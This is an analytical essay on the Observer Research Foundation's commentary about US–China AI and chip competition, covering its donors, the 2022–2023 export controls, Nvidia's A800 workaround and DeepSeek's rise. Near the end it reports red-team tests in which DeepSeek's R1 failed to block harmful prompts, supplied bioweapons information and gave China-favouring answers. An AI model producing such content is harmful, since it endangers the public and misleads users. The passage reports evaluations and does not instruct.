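# The Observer Research Foundation on US–China AI Competition and the Geopolitics of Technology

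## The Observer Research Foundation and its vocabulary of technology and power

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) is a public policy think tank in New Delhi, with offices in Mumbai and Kolkata. It began work in 1990 and publishes on foreign policy, security, economics, energy and technology. Since about 2020 it has published regularly on the contest between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI) and the advanced chips it runs on. Much of that writing is about India, which buys technology from both countries, has a disputed border with China, and makes no leading-edge chips.

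ORF traces its founding to the economic reforms of the early 1990s, when it brought economists and policymakers together to present a reform agenda. It has since become more international. Its president, Samir Saran, works on technology policy and global governance, and it has affiliates in North America and the Middle East. The Washington affiliate, ORF America, was established in 2020 and covers security, technology policy, energy and economic development.

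Outside India, people are most likely to know ORF for the Raisina Dialogue, an annual geopolitics conference in New Delhi that it has run with India's Ministry of External Affairs since 2016. The 2026 edition had about 2,700 in-person participants, according to the news site New Kerala (2026), and one of its six themes was "Tomorrowland: Towards a Tech-topia".

ORF's website files Expert Speak pieces and other commentaries under essays, and most of these are short responses to events. Issue briefs, special reports and occasional papers count as long-form. A commentary published the week a new chip rule comes out is a first reading of that rule, and it would be unfair to judge it by the standard of an occasional paper with an abstract and references. ORF attaches a notice to its commentaries that the views belong to the author, and it says it wants writers who "question dominant narratives"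 as well as those who share them. ORF therefore has no position of its own on American chip policy, though individual authors do. One of them, Vivek Mishra, argued against both techno-nationalism and the American chip rules.

### Reliance, the ministry and the claim to independence

ORF calls its work "non-partisan, independent". Critics who dispute this usually point first to Reliance Industries, the conglomerate that Dhirubhai Ambani built and his son Mukesh now chairs.

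The Caravan's *Readiness and Reliance* (2019), an investigation by a Delhi magazine, goes back to 1986, when the Indian Express accused Reliance of manipulating its share price and evading duties. Dhirubhai Ambani wanted a newspaper in which to respond. His son-in-law bought a struggling Bombay weekly, which became the Observer of Business and Politics in December 1989. The first editor left within months to advise the new prime minister, and Ambani replaced him with RK Mishra, whom he trusted. ORF opened in September 1990. The Caravan's *Parent Entity* (2020) describes ORF as founded "under the watch of Dhirubhai Ambani" and calls Reliance by far its largest donor over the years.

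ORF's own accounts support the claim about money. It publishes separate quarterly lists of domestic and foreign contributions. In the year to March 2025, contributions totalled about 554 million rupees, and eight donors gave four-fifths of that.

| Donor, April 2024 to March 2025 | Million rupees | Share of all declared contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries | 225.0 | 41% |
| Aramco Asia India (Saudi state oil company) | 85.1 | 15% |
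| Gates Foundation | 42.0 | 8% |
| International Sustainable Energy Foundation | 24.0 | 4% |
| US Department of State | 22.3 | 4% |
| MacArthur Foundation | 20.9 | 4% |
| Indian Ports Association | 18.9 | 3% |
| India's Ministry of External Affairs | 15.5 | 3% |

Among domestic donors alone, Reliance's share was 61%. Reliance gave core funding, which an institution can spend on salaries and rent, while every other domestic donor that year paid for a specific project. Losing Reliance would therefore leave less money for general expenses, whereas the loss of a project donor would affect only one project.

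ORF has become less dependent on Reliance as other donors have arrived. Reliance gave 213 million rupees in the year to March 2017, which was 77% of domestic contributions. Its giving fell to roughly half that amount in the first pandemic year and then recovered. Foreign funding has grown quickly, from about 185 million rupees in the year to March 2025 to 295 million the year after, when nearly two-thirds came from the Gates Foundation. The MacArthur Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* grant page records $500,000 over two years from 2024. ORF declared two MacArthur payments, in September 2024 and August 2025, that add up to almost exactly that amount at the exchange rates of the time.

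Several donors have a stake in the geopolitics of technology. Google and Microsoft appear repeatedly. Qualcomm, an American chip designer, gave 4.9 million rupees in March 2024. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company at the centre of the 5G disputes, appears once, with a million rupees for a project in late 2016.

The Caravan's other complaint is that ORF had become "increasingly an overt agent in Indian diplomacy". S. Jaishankar became external affairs minister in May 2019, and that September his son Dhruva joined ORF to direct its new American initiative. Two years earlier, when the father was foreign secretary and the son worked at the think tank Brookings India, Dhruva Jaishankar had told the same reporter that a "firewall" separated his professional and personal lives, citing as an example that his father had never spoken at Brookings India. In January 2020 the minister launched a book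 by ORF's president, and father and son both spoke at Raisina. ORF paid much of the conference's cost, and the ministry contributed official standing and some funds.

The donor lists show who paid ORF but not who influenced what its papers say, and neither Caravan article ties a donor to a particular claim about chips or China. A reader could still reasonably expect ORF's writers on Chinese AI to be reluctant to attack the Indian government directly and to be warm towards Washington. Sarkar, in *Think tanks in India and the United States*, observes that Delhi's foreign policy institutes, including ORF, usually endorse stronger ties with the United States. Mishra's case against the American chip rules does not fit the expected warmth towards Washington, which is a good reason to test the suspicion of bias author by author.

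### Why chips give a few countries leverage

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs improve. To answer a user's question, the model runs the new input through the finished parameters. Both training and answering require an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, most of which can be done in parallel. An ordinary processor handles a few tasks at a time, while a graphics processing unit, or GPU, originally designed for drawing images, does thousands of small calculations at once, so it suits AI far better. The processing power available to a developer is called compute. The Takshashila Institution's *Why AI Governance Must Contend With Semiconductor Geopolitics* stresses that AI depends on chips for both training and deployment. A country short of good chips therefore trains fewer large models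 and serves fewer users with the ones it has. It can make do with older chips, but it then needs more of them, more electricity and more time.

No country makes the best chips alone. American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the chips used for AI. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using lithography machines, which print the circuits. The most advanced of these machines come only from the Dutch company ASML. South Korean firms lead in the fast memory that sits beside the processor. An article in ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, describes the supply chain as scattered overall, with each specialised step concentrated in a handful of countries.

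That combination creates the leverage. If the Dutch government refuses a licence for an ASML machine, the buyer has no other supplier. Governments use this leverage through export controls, which require a firm to get a government licence before selling listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. The same pattern also limits Washington, because the United States shares control of the steps with its partners. An American ban works well only if the Dutch, the Japanese, the Taiwanese and the South Koreans go along with it or have it forced on them.

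Recent ORF authors start from this leverage. Nandi (2025), in *India's Semiconductor Ambitions and Global Competitiveness*, calls chips a "strategic lever" and wants India to assess its economic dependence on China while presenting itself to others as a trusted partner. Tripathi (2025), in *The Evolving Semiconductor Supply Chain Landscape*, recalls the serious trouble the fragmented supply chain caused during the COVID-19 pandemic and describes US–China competition as "essentially boiling down to a technology war". That phrase is too strong, since the two countries would dispute Taiwan and the trade balance even without chips, but it shows how central the subject has become at ORF.

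### Techno-nationalism and decoupling

Techno-nationalism is the view that a country's technological capability is a matter of national power and security, something to build at home and deny to rivals. Decoupling is the deliberate separation of two countries' supply chains, investment, research and technology markets. The two often occur together and are often confused, but techno-nationalism is an outlook, while decoupling is something governments and firms do. India has plenty of techno-nationalism but has only partly decoupled from China. Brookings' *India's technology competition with China* (2023), a podcast episode, lists Indian bans on Chinese social media and gaming apps and restrictions on Chinese investment in Indian technology firms. Yet the dependence on China that Nandi wants India to confront was still there two years later.

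Abhivardhan (2026), in a brief for the Institute for Security and Development Policy in Stockholm, argues that "semiconductor nationalism" is politically easier to sustain than full decoupling in AI, because officials can stop chips at ports and factories, while data, talent, code and models are harder to contain. Decoupling also meets resistance in both countries. American businesses and universities want market access and research partners, and private Chinese companies still prefer global markets and international standards despite nationalist rhetoric about self-reliance. In his account, the chip war therefore escalates while the two countries' AI ecosystems remain partly interoperable.

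The comparison seems right, but a company can rent time on a chip in another country's data centre without importing anything through customs. Controlling the chip itself is therefore weaker than controlling how it is used.

In a paper on the chip shortage, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought a technological decoupling seemed to be under way but declined to predict its course, since most technologies do not develop in a straight line. It worried that the drive for self-sufficiency would produce supply chains whose parts do not work with one another. Technical standards, the agreed specifications that let one firm's component fit another's product, would become the next area of conflict. A country that buys from both the United States and China might then have to choose one system, which would be worse for it than high prices.

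### "Geotech" and "geotechnography"

Two newer words hover around this subject, and they are easy to confuse.

"Geotech" is short for the geopolitics of technology, meaning technology as both a source of power between states and something they compete for. ORF does not appear to have defined the word or used it as a working concept. The best-known institution to use it is the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank with a GeoTech Center. The Indian technology analyst Trisha Ray was associate director there by November 2023, when she appeared on the Brookings podcast. ORF America also lists a chapter by Ray and Andreas Kuehn among its publications, but her connection to both institutions is no reason to attribute the Atlantic Council's term to ORF.

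Indian institutions have mostly used the longer phrase. The Takshashila Institution's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme* studies "the geopolitics of technology from an Indian national interest perspective". Carnegie India's *2022 Global Technology Summit*, which the foreign ministry co-hosted, took "Geopolitics of Technology" as its theme, although the minister's session used another coinage, "geo-digital". "Geotech" is harmless as an abbreviation of the full phrase but adds nothing to its meaning.

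Saran and his ORF colleague Anirban Sarma coined "geotechnography" for their 2025 book *GeoTechnoGraphy: Mapping Power and Identity in the Digital Age*. A review on the Indian site Brhat defines the term as "a collision of geography, technology, and society". The book argues that people once took their identity largely from the place where they lived, and now take much of it from online communities that cross borders, which it calls cloud societies. Geography still matters in this account, because online movements feed back into real places as protests or election results.

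In *2 experts on the 'design flaws' in today's era*, an extract published by the World Economic Forum, Saran and Sarma (2025) trace the trouble to four flaws. First, platforms carry the values of the place that built them, so American assumptions about free speech reach countries with other limits. Second, private companies have come between citizens and the state. In 2024, for example, WhatsApp threatened to leave India if the government insisted on breaking its encryption. Third, innovation happens in Silicon Valley and regulation in Brussels, which leaves poorer countries to live with principles that others have declared universal. Fourth, countries differ in their capacity to cope, a "capabilities asymmetry" they illustrate with Nigeria, which suspended Twitter for seven months from June 2021. Twitter had just deleted a post by Nigeria's president, however, which explains the suspension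 at least as well. Saran and Sarma propose light regulation that involves companies and citizens as well as governments.

The phrase "geopolitics of technology" directs attention to states and tends to miss companies and citizens, which a good deal of the book concerns. But the book is not much help with the US–China contest. The extract mentions China once, in a count of significant AI models for 2023: 61 from the United States, 21 from the European Union and 15 from China. A scheme with innovators in California and regulators in Brussels has no obvious place for a country that does both on a large scale and exports the results. Of the eight chapter titles that Bhattacharji Rose lists in *GeoTechnography*, one is on AI and none are on chips or export controls.

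The next paper to use "geotechnography", *Swords and Shields* (Saran and Ray Goswami, 2026), is an ORF occasional paper on how intelligence agencies must adapt. It uses the word for the blurring of online and offline experience. A Lokmat Times news report on the paper, *Global Intelligence faces rapid transformation, India must strengthen capabilities*, explains that this matters to intelligence agencies because political loyalties and narratives can now change quickly across borders. But the paper's abstract lists competition between states over rare earths and supply chains as a separate factor, so the word still does not cover the struggle over hardware, even when its inventor uses it.

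Other ORF authors have not needed it for that purpose either. In *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale*, an ORF issue brief on the giant data centres that house AI chips, Heyes (2026) asks which states can secure advanced compute. She examines where the resources are, where the infrastructure can go, and which rules govern the data. A theory of geography and technology ought to cover this material, but she calls the subject geopolitics.

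## Decoupling and the first chip controls, 2020 to 2024

In early 2020 the technology dispute between the United States and China was mostly about Huawei and 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. Washington wanted other countries to keep Huawei's equipment out, arguing that whoever supplies a network may be able to spy on it. India had not decided whether to do so. Its communications minister had announced in December 2019 that anyone could join the country's 5G trials, and Huawei had reportedly offered a "no backdoor" agreement that would let New Delhi ban it if there was serious evidence of a breach.

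In *US and China*, an occasional paper dated 9 June 2020, Manoj Joshi, a distinguished fellow at ORF, separated decoupling from deglobalisation. Firms had been moving factories out of China for years because wages there were rising, which was an ordinary business decision, whereas decoupling was a political choice. He thought China had moved first by shutting Google and Facebook out of its internet and building up its own companies under that protection. China's weak point was chips. By his figures, it made 5% of the world's supply, compared with America's 45%, and its products were five to ten years behind. He thought Beijing could do little about this quickly, though its funding might eventually help create Chinese firms able to make world-class lithography machines.

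Joshi saw three options for Washington. It could widen its technology bans, perhaps to every industry in Made in China 2025, Beijing's ten-year plan for advanced manufacturing. It could outspend China on research and education, or it could keep using tariffs and diplomacy to press China to behave better, preferably with Europe and Japan. He thought wider bans were the riskiest option because Apple, Intel, Qualcomm and others earned so much in China. He took American hesitation over Huawei as proof, since Washington restricted the company in May 2019 but took another year to act against its supply of American technology from abroad.

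Indian ministers hoped to attract the factories that left China, but Joshi was doubtful. In a sample of 56 relocating companies studied by the bank Nomura, India accounted for three of the 82 possible destinations named. He thought that if the world split into two technology systems, India would fit naturally into the American one, but that it could not become a manufacturing power without East Asian supply chains that ran through China. He advised India to keep its options with China open.

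### Galwan and the 5G decision

Six days later Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with iron rods and stones in the Galwan Valley, on the disputed border in Ladakh, and 20 Indians died. Joshi responded in The Quint with *Can India Still Avoid Becoming Collateral Damage In US-China Row?*. He argued for strategic autonomy, India's aim of staying free to choose its partners rather than binding itself to one great power. While India stayed independent, he wrote, it could use that independence to bargain for good behaviour from China. If Beijing concluded that India had joined the American camp, "all bets are off". The commentary does not mention Huawei or chips, but it is relevant to them because Beijing might read a decision to exclude Huawei as a sign that India was joining the American side.

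Harsh Pant and Aarshi Tirkey, also of ORF, first defended delay but later came to favour sending it. In *The 5G Question and India's Conundrum* (2020), an article in Orbis, they described a government and a telecoms industry that disagreed about buying from China, and suggested that India's apparent dithering might be a sensible "wait and watch" policy. The industry had reasons to hesitate, because operators were short of money and already worked with Huawei, which held about 24% of India's telecoms equipment market according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada.

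By the following spring, India had approved 5G trials with equipment from Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and India's own C-DOT, and had left Huawei out. In *India Draws a Line in the 5G Sand*, Pant and Tirkey (2021) called the Galwan clash the decisive turning point. India had responded to the clash by banning more than 260 Chinese apps, and it was working more closely on technology with the United States, Australia and the European Union. Pant and Tirkey welcomed the clarity after the wait and thought a market of India's size might sway other undecided countries.

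Pant and Tirkey noted that India had not banned Huawei outright, although they cited news reports that procurement rules would do so by June. India instead required operators to buy from sources the government trusted, and never banned Huawei by name. When 5G service began in October 2022, the main private carriers were using Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. Pant and Tirkey were right about the direction of India's policy, but India kept some of the ambiguity they thought it was leaving behind, so Joshi's advice remained partly valid.

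Excluding a supplier also has economic costs. In a separate study of national responses to 5G, Tirkey shared the Carnegie Endowment's worry that 5G could split into incompatible systems, and warned that this could mean smaller production runs and higher transaction costs. A country that buys its equipment abroad would pay those costs whichever network it chose.

### Record exports in a year of decoupling

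On 16 December 2020 the Observer Research Foundation published Abhijit Mukhopadhyay's *Decoupling from China may be tricky while Chinese exports are surging*. The Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT, reported in *China's overall exports boosted by global demand for technology products* (2020) that China's exports in November were 21% higher than a year earlier. Exports to the European Union rose 9%, while exports to the United States rose 46%, even though it was supposedly decoupling from China. Exports of computers and their parts rose 34%, and those of mobile phones 29%. Tang noted in *US-China decoupling*, a South China Morning Post report, that China's trade surplus with the United States was the largest since Donald Trump took office.

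Verma (2023), in *Asia Policy*, judged that India's attempts to buy less from China had also failed so far, since trade between the two countries was higher in 2021 than in 2019 or 2020. Verma thought the attempts were badly aimed because India takes such a small share of China's exports and investment that cutting them barely hurts China, while Indian firms lose suppliers they cannot easily replace.

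All this is strong evidence against decoupling as a general policy, at least over a few years, but much weaker evidence about chips. China can sell a record number of laptops while still depending on foreign companies for the best processors. The next American measures targeted that dependence rather than laptop sales.

### The October 2022 thresholds and the A800

ORF's *China's Tech Challenge* traces American complaints about unfair Chinese technology practices to a 2017 investigation by the US Trade Representative, which objected to forced technology transfer, licensing on below-market terms, strategic acquisitions and cyber theft. China could in principle have settled these complaints by changing its conduct, but by late 2022 Washington's aim had changed. The Takshashila Institution's *High-Technology Geopolitics in the Post-Pandemic World* recounts an American official's statement that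 being ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States would try to widen the gap. A few weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department issued its rules on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

For AI chips the rules set two thresholds, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both.

The first measured processing power, which the department calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100, which much of the AI industry then relied on, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which put it over the limit at 4,992 (312 × 16).

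The second threshold was an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. A large model does not fit on one processor, so developers split the work across hundreds or thousands of them, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. The A100's interconnect ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the chip met both thresholds and Nvidia could no longer sell it freely to China.

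Nvidia responded by reducing only the interconnect speed. The A800 kept the A100's processing score of 4,992 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, so it reached the processing threshold but not the interconnect threshold. Nvidia later made the same change to the H100, the A100's much faster successor, and called the Chinese version the H800.

| Chip | Processing score (limit 4,800) | Interconnect, gigabytes a second (limit 600) | Licence for China, October 2022 | Licence for China, October 2023 |
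|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Required | Required |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not required | Required |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Required | Required |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Not required | Required |

A rough calculation suggests that the A800's interconnect, which is a third slower than the A100's, slows training only modestly. Suppose a group of A100s spends 0.8 seconds of each training step calculating and 0.2 seconds exchanging data. On A800s, the calculation still takes 0.8 seconds but the exchange takes 0.3, so each step takes 10% longer. The slowdown is smaller if the chips calculate and communicate at the same time. It is larger for jobs that involve a lot of communication, and it was larger for the H800, whose interconnect was less than half as fast as the H100's.

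American officials had assumed that Chinese buyers would have to fall back on the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and that designing a new chip to fit between the thresholds would take years, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. But chipmakers build in spare parts and electrical fuses so that they can switch off a defective component and still sell the chip. Nvidia made the A800 almost immediately by blowing fuses on finished A100s to slow their interconnect. The H800 required minor redesign.

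Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not change the rule until October 2023. The revision dropped interconnect speed as a condition, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence, and the A800 and H800 both exceeded it. The department also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area, to stop companies from getting round the limit with clusters of smaller chips.

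In the year between the two rules, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China were more than $9 billion. Some of that was for chips with little use in AI, so the total is an upper bound on what the gap was worth. CSIS also cites reporting that there was practically no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were on sale, which is good evidence that the slower interconnect mattered little to buyers. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that startled markets in 2025, reported training on H800s.

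### Rajagopalan on the chips war

ORF's fullest account of the October 2022 controls, *The U.S. escalates chips war with China* (Rajagopalan 2023), appeared in mid-2023 and treats them as a security measure. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, who directed ORF's Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology, begins with China's military growth and its use of force against its neighbours, and presents technology as part of the same problem.

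She draws her explanation of the controls' purpose largely from Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS. The United States wanted to deprive China of high-end AI chips and block each way of replacing them. It restricted American chip-design software so that Chinese firms could not design substitutes, and American manufacturing equipment so that they could not produce them. It also restricted the components of that equipment, in case China tried to build its own. American citizens now needed approval to work with Chinese chipmakers. According to one report, this affected about 200 passport holders, mostly people who had returned from the United States to China or Taiwan.

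In this account, the earlier, narrower policy had failed. Under Barack Obama, Washington stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres but still allowed sales to commercial buyers, and shell companies bought them for the military. China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian firms and the armed forces share technology, made it hard to separate military from commercial buyers. That is a good argument for controls on the whole country. But such controls also hurt civilian researchers and companies, even though they are aimed at the army, and Rajagopalan says little about this harm.

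She expected severe pain for China "at least in the short term". By one estimate she cites, China had put about $150 billion into chips between 2014 and 2020, and it still could not make the most advanced ones without Western equipment. (Elsewhere she converts 1 trillion yuan of Chinese investment into $1.45 billion, which should be about $145 billion.) She was less sure about the longer term. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, said it was already making 7-nanometre chips without the most advanced lithography machines, and Beijing was preparing to subsidise its strongest firms without a funding cap. She quotes Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, who thought higher costs would hurt Chinese consumer devices but would not stop military use, and that the controls could become less effective over time.

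Taiwan gets much less attention. Rajagopalan puts it at the centre of the contest because TSMC makes 84% of the most advanced chips, but she doesn't forecast how the controls would affect the island or the company's sales. Joshi had been more concrete three years earlier, noting that in the same month Washington pressed TSMC to break with Huawei and persuaded it to build a $12 billion factory in Arizona. According to Rajagopalan, the American share of world chipmaking capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2021, which helps explain the Arizona deal. Joshi's 45% was therefore probably American companies' share of sales, wherever their chips were made.

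She describes both pressure and opportunity for other states. The United States had threatened "extraterritorial measures" against partners that did not follow its lead. Japan and the Netherlands joined the controls in January 2023 after about two years of talks, despite fears for their own equipment makers. The European Union hoped to double its share of the chip market to 20% by 2030. The Japanese component maker Kyocera was building at home because it no longer thought it made sense to produce in China for export. India also wanted chip factories, but she thought it was short of the right skills and that it was too early to judge its programme.

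Rajagopalan's paper omits the A800. She refers to the processors that Nvidia and AMD "used to sell to China", as though the trade had ended, when Nvidia was legally selling close equivalents there in large numbers. She mistook the rule's intended effect, which Allen had described well in October 2022, for its actual effect. By April 2023, the A800 had been on the market for months.

### Who would pay

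The Observer Research Foundation published Vivek Mishra's *The Great U.S.-China Tech Decoupling: Perils of Techno-Nationalism* on 4 March 2023, a month before Rajagopalan's paper, and a Hindi version on 14 March. Mishra's title presents techno-nationalism itself as a danger, whereas Rajagopalan starts from the danger posed by China.

Rajagopalan disagrees most clearly with Joshi, over what the controls would cost America and its partners. Joshi expected broad restrictions to hurt both sides, because American companies needed their Chinese customers. Rajagopalan records the worries of Dutch and Japanese firms but writes mainly about China's losses. Nvidia's A800 chip supports Joshi's view, because the company had so much to lose in China that it found a way to keep selling there within weeks, which weakened the controls for a year. Both were right about the allies. Joshi had said in 2020 that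 the United States would do better acting with its friends than alone, and Rajagopalan called Dutch and Japanese participation a critical advantage.

Whether the controls worked depends on the period. Her prediction of immediate pain was more accurate for chipmaking equipment than for AI chips, which were seriously restricted only after the October 2023 revision. The longer-term doubts she reported have proved largely right. CSIS, which supports the controls, concluded in 2025 that they could at best slow China's efforts. In February of that year, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that his earlier worries about advanced chip production had eased, and that a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies aimed at over 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. Ren had an incentive to sound confident in front of Xi, but CSIS thought the forecast should be taken seriously.

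By 2023, Western governments had begun to speak of de-risking, by which they meant reducing their dependence on China for selected critical goods while continuing other trade. *China's Response to 'De-risking' Strategy of the West* (2023), by Kalpit Mankikar, who writes on China for ORF, examines how Beijing assessed these efforts and how it was responding. China's recovery was disappointing at the time, and the government had set a modest growth target of 5%. Xi had complained in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were trying to "contain and encircle" China, so the milder term "de-risking" was unlikely to reassure Beijing.

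China is also likely to look for leverage of its own. Mankikar (2025), in *China's Pushback Against the U.S*, describes China developing a framework of export controls in anticipation of Trump's return, with new urgency after the November 2024 election. China had started earlier, with a general export control law that took effect in December 2020. In August 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. The requirement covered sales to buyers in every country, including Indian manufacturers that had no part in the American rules.

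## DeepSeek and the reassessment of Chinese AI, 2025 to 2026

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, and DeepSeek reported results on a par with OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), compared with OpenAI's $60 for o1. It also published R1's trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware could run the model without paying DeepSeek.

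Investors had been paying high prices for Nvidia's shares because they expected better AI would always need more of its chips. In December DeepSeek reported that training V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1, had cost less than $6 million. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a record for the American stock market. The Nasdaq index fell by more than 3% that day, according to Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). ORF's two long studies of DeepSeek cite the same Guardian article and both put the index's loss at more than $1 trillion, but one gives the period as a single day and the other as a week.

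### Batra on the "DeepSeek moment"

*Global AI's 'DeepSeek Moment'* (Batra, 2025), an ORF special report, came first, in May 2025. Batra thinks it premature and perhaps misleading to call R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that startled Washington in 1957. According to some reports, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, stockpiled between 10,000 and 50,000 Nvidia chips before the export controls took effect. According to others, the company bought chips illegally through Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

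Batra also gives the calmer view that DeepSeek's young engineers were simply finishing a piece of work before the Chinese New Year. The report's opening instead describes DeepSeek as China's response to Stargate, Donald Trump's $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, but Trump announced Stargate the day after R1 came out.

Batra attributes much of DeepSeek's efficiency to two techniques. The first is a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model contains many smaller networks but uses only a few of them on any given piece of text, so each answer takes far less arithmetic. (Batra says the method saves memory, but the computer still has to hold all the networks.) The second is reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used to train the model to reason. The model attempted problems whose answers a simple rule could check, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct ones. DeepSeek then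 added some conventional training on worked examples, because the model's answers mixed languages and were hard to read.

The report is less consistent on cost. Batra compares DeepSeek's figure with the more than $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited as the cost of training GPT-4, and notes that DeepSeek's figure excludes research. In the conclusion, Batra nevertheless credits DeepSeek with remarkable results on "1/50th of the resources".

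The usual rate of progress is a better yardstick. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, while hardware performance for the same money doubles every two years. DeepSeek published V3 about 21 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In that time, algorithms alone would cut the cost roughly sixfold (2^(21/8)) and hardware by a further factor of 1.8 (2^(21/24)), so the cost of a $100 million model should have fallen to about $9 million. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million. The two companies may have counted different expenses, but on these figures V3 was somewhat ahead of the trend, far less than fifty times.

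Batra leaves open whether cheap models would hurt the chip business. They might if small models running on phones and laptops took work away from data centres. Or the Jevons paradox might apply, in which an efficiency gain makes something so cheap that total use rises. The limited Indian evidence suggests the second outcome. A partner at the law firm Trilegal, quoted in KrASIA's *Indian companies look to Chinese LLMs as AI costs bite*, called companies' token bills "a serious issue" long after R1 had supposedly made AI cheap.

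The most useful passage in Batra's report is a footnote explaining that whatever people type into DeepSeek's own chatbot goes to servers in China, but if a company downloads the model and runs it at home, the data stays where the company keeps it. The Carnegie Endowment similarly found that the Indian government's restrictions on DeepSeek's Chinese-hosted services were mainly about where data is stored. This distinction is central to much of the later argument about dependence.

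### The dependency argument

Six months later, Nandi and Balasubramani (2025) gave a more pessimistic reading in *DeepSeek and Global AI Innovation*, an ORF issue brief. They argue that developers everywhere adopt DeepSeek's weights quickly because they are good, cheap to run and free to modify. In their account, China gains sovereignty because its brokers, carmakers and government offices can use a domestic model instead of depending on a Western one. Other countries build the same model into their finance, health care and administration, and become newly dependent on China. Once their workflows depend on DeepSeek, switching becomes expensive and their domestic models struggle to find users.

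The brief connects this to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, which it says has more than 20,000 projects in 150 countries. It argues that if DeepSeek became entrenched in critical sectors abroad, China might control technical standards and gather economic intelligence. The brief does not name an infrastructure project that uses DeepSeek, so this is a warning about what could happen. The warning looks a bit less speculative now, because Kotasthane (2026), in *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won't Last*, reports that 29 countries have agreed to a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organisation, and likens it to the Belt and Road.

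The brief treats DeepSeek and the Chinese state as almost the same thing throughout. It describes "China" as releasing R1 and suggests the timing could be retaliation for the chip controls. Its best evidence is a report by Exiger, a supply-chain risk firm, which found that DeepSeek's researchers had worked on nearly 400 AI projects for the Chinese military. That finding is a good reason to keep DeepSeek's app off government phones, but it doesn't show that Beijing planned the release.

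The figures come from DeepSeek itself, the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, the security companies Cisco and Enkrypt AI, and two websites that compile statistics, Backlinko and SQ Magazine.

| Figure in the brief | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the official training run | Under $6 million | DeepSeek |
| Total spending on servers | About $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them | SemiAnalysis |
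| Monthly users worldwide, April 2025 | 96.88 million | Backlinko |
| India's share of monthly users | 20%, second to China | SQ Magazine |
| New startups with DeepSeek in their infrastructure | 58% | SQ Magazine |
| Harmful prompts that R1 failed to block | 100% (Llama 3.1 405B: 96%; GPT-4o: 86%) | Cisco |
| R1 answers that favoured China | 91.2% (114 of 125) | Enkrypt AI |

The two cost figures are compatible because one covers a single training run and the other covers machines that a company uses for years to run experiments and serve customers. Nandi and Balasubramani are right that the smaller figure misleads newcomers about the cost of entry. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. If that is true, OpenAI bore some of the cost of DeepSeek's model.

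The jailbreak result is weak evidence about Chinese AI in particular, because the test was small and two leading American models also failed most of the time. Cisco used 50 prompts, a number the brief leaves out, and R1 failed on two more than Meta's Llama and seven more than GPT-4o. The brief cites stronger evidence from a separate test by Anthropic, which found that DeepSeek produced rare information about bioweapons without any blocks. Batra also observes that with open weights, a malicious user may be able to disable whatever safeguards there are.

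Enkrypt AI tested DeepSeek's models with more than 300 prompts on 12 subjects, including Tiananmen Square, the Kargil war between India and Pakistan, and Taiwan's chip industry. Beijing has a position on most of these subjects, so the 91.2% figure does not measure bias in R1's answers generally, and the brief gives no other model's score for comparison. I still think the test is the brief's best evidence of harm, because a downloaded model can keep its bias, and an Indian school or ministry is unlikely to check every historical answer. The brief's explanation for the bias is weaker, because it says DeepSeek trained on Chinese social media and government-approved sources but also says that the company does not release its training data.

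### Users, downloads and the cost of leaving

India's 20% share refers to users of DeepSeek's service. It matters for privacy because their data goes to China, but it is weak evidence of how many Indian companies have built products on the model's weights. The 58% figure for startups would be more relevant if the brief identified the startups surveyed.

Better evidence has since mostly supported Nandi and Balasubramani on the spread of Chinese models, though they put too much emphasis on DeepSeek. Alibaba's Qwen models have nearly a billion cumulative downloads, according to a count in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Policy Circle's *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* also reports that Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads during 2025. Downloads overstate use, because one developer may fetch the same model many times, but an investor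 told KrASIA that several Indian consumer startups were using Chinese open-weight models to cut costs by an "order of magnitude".

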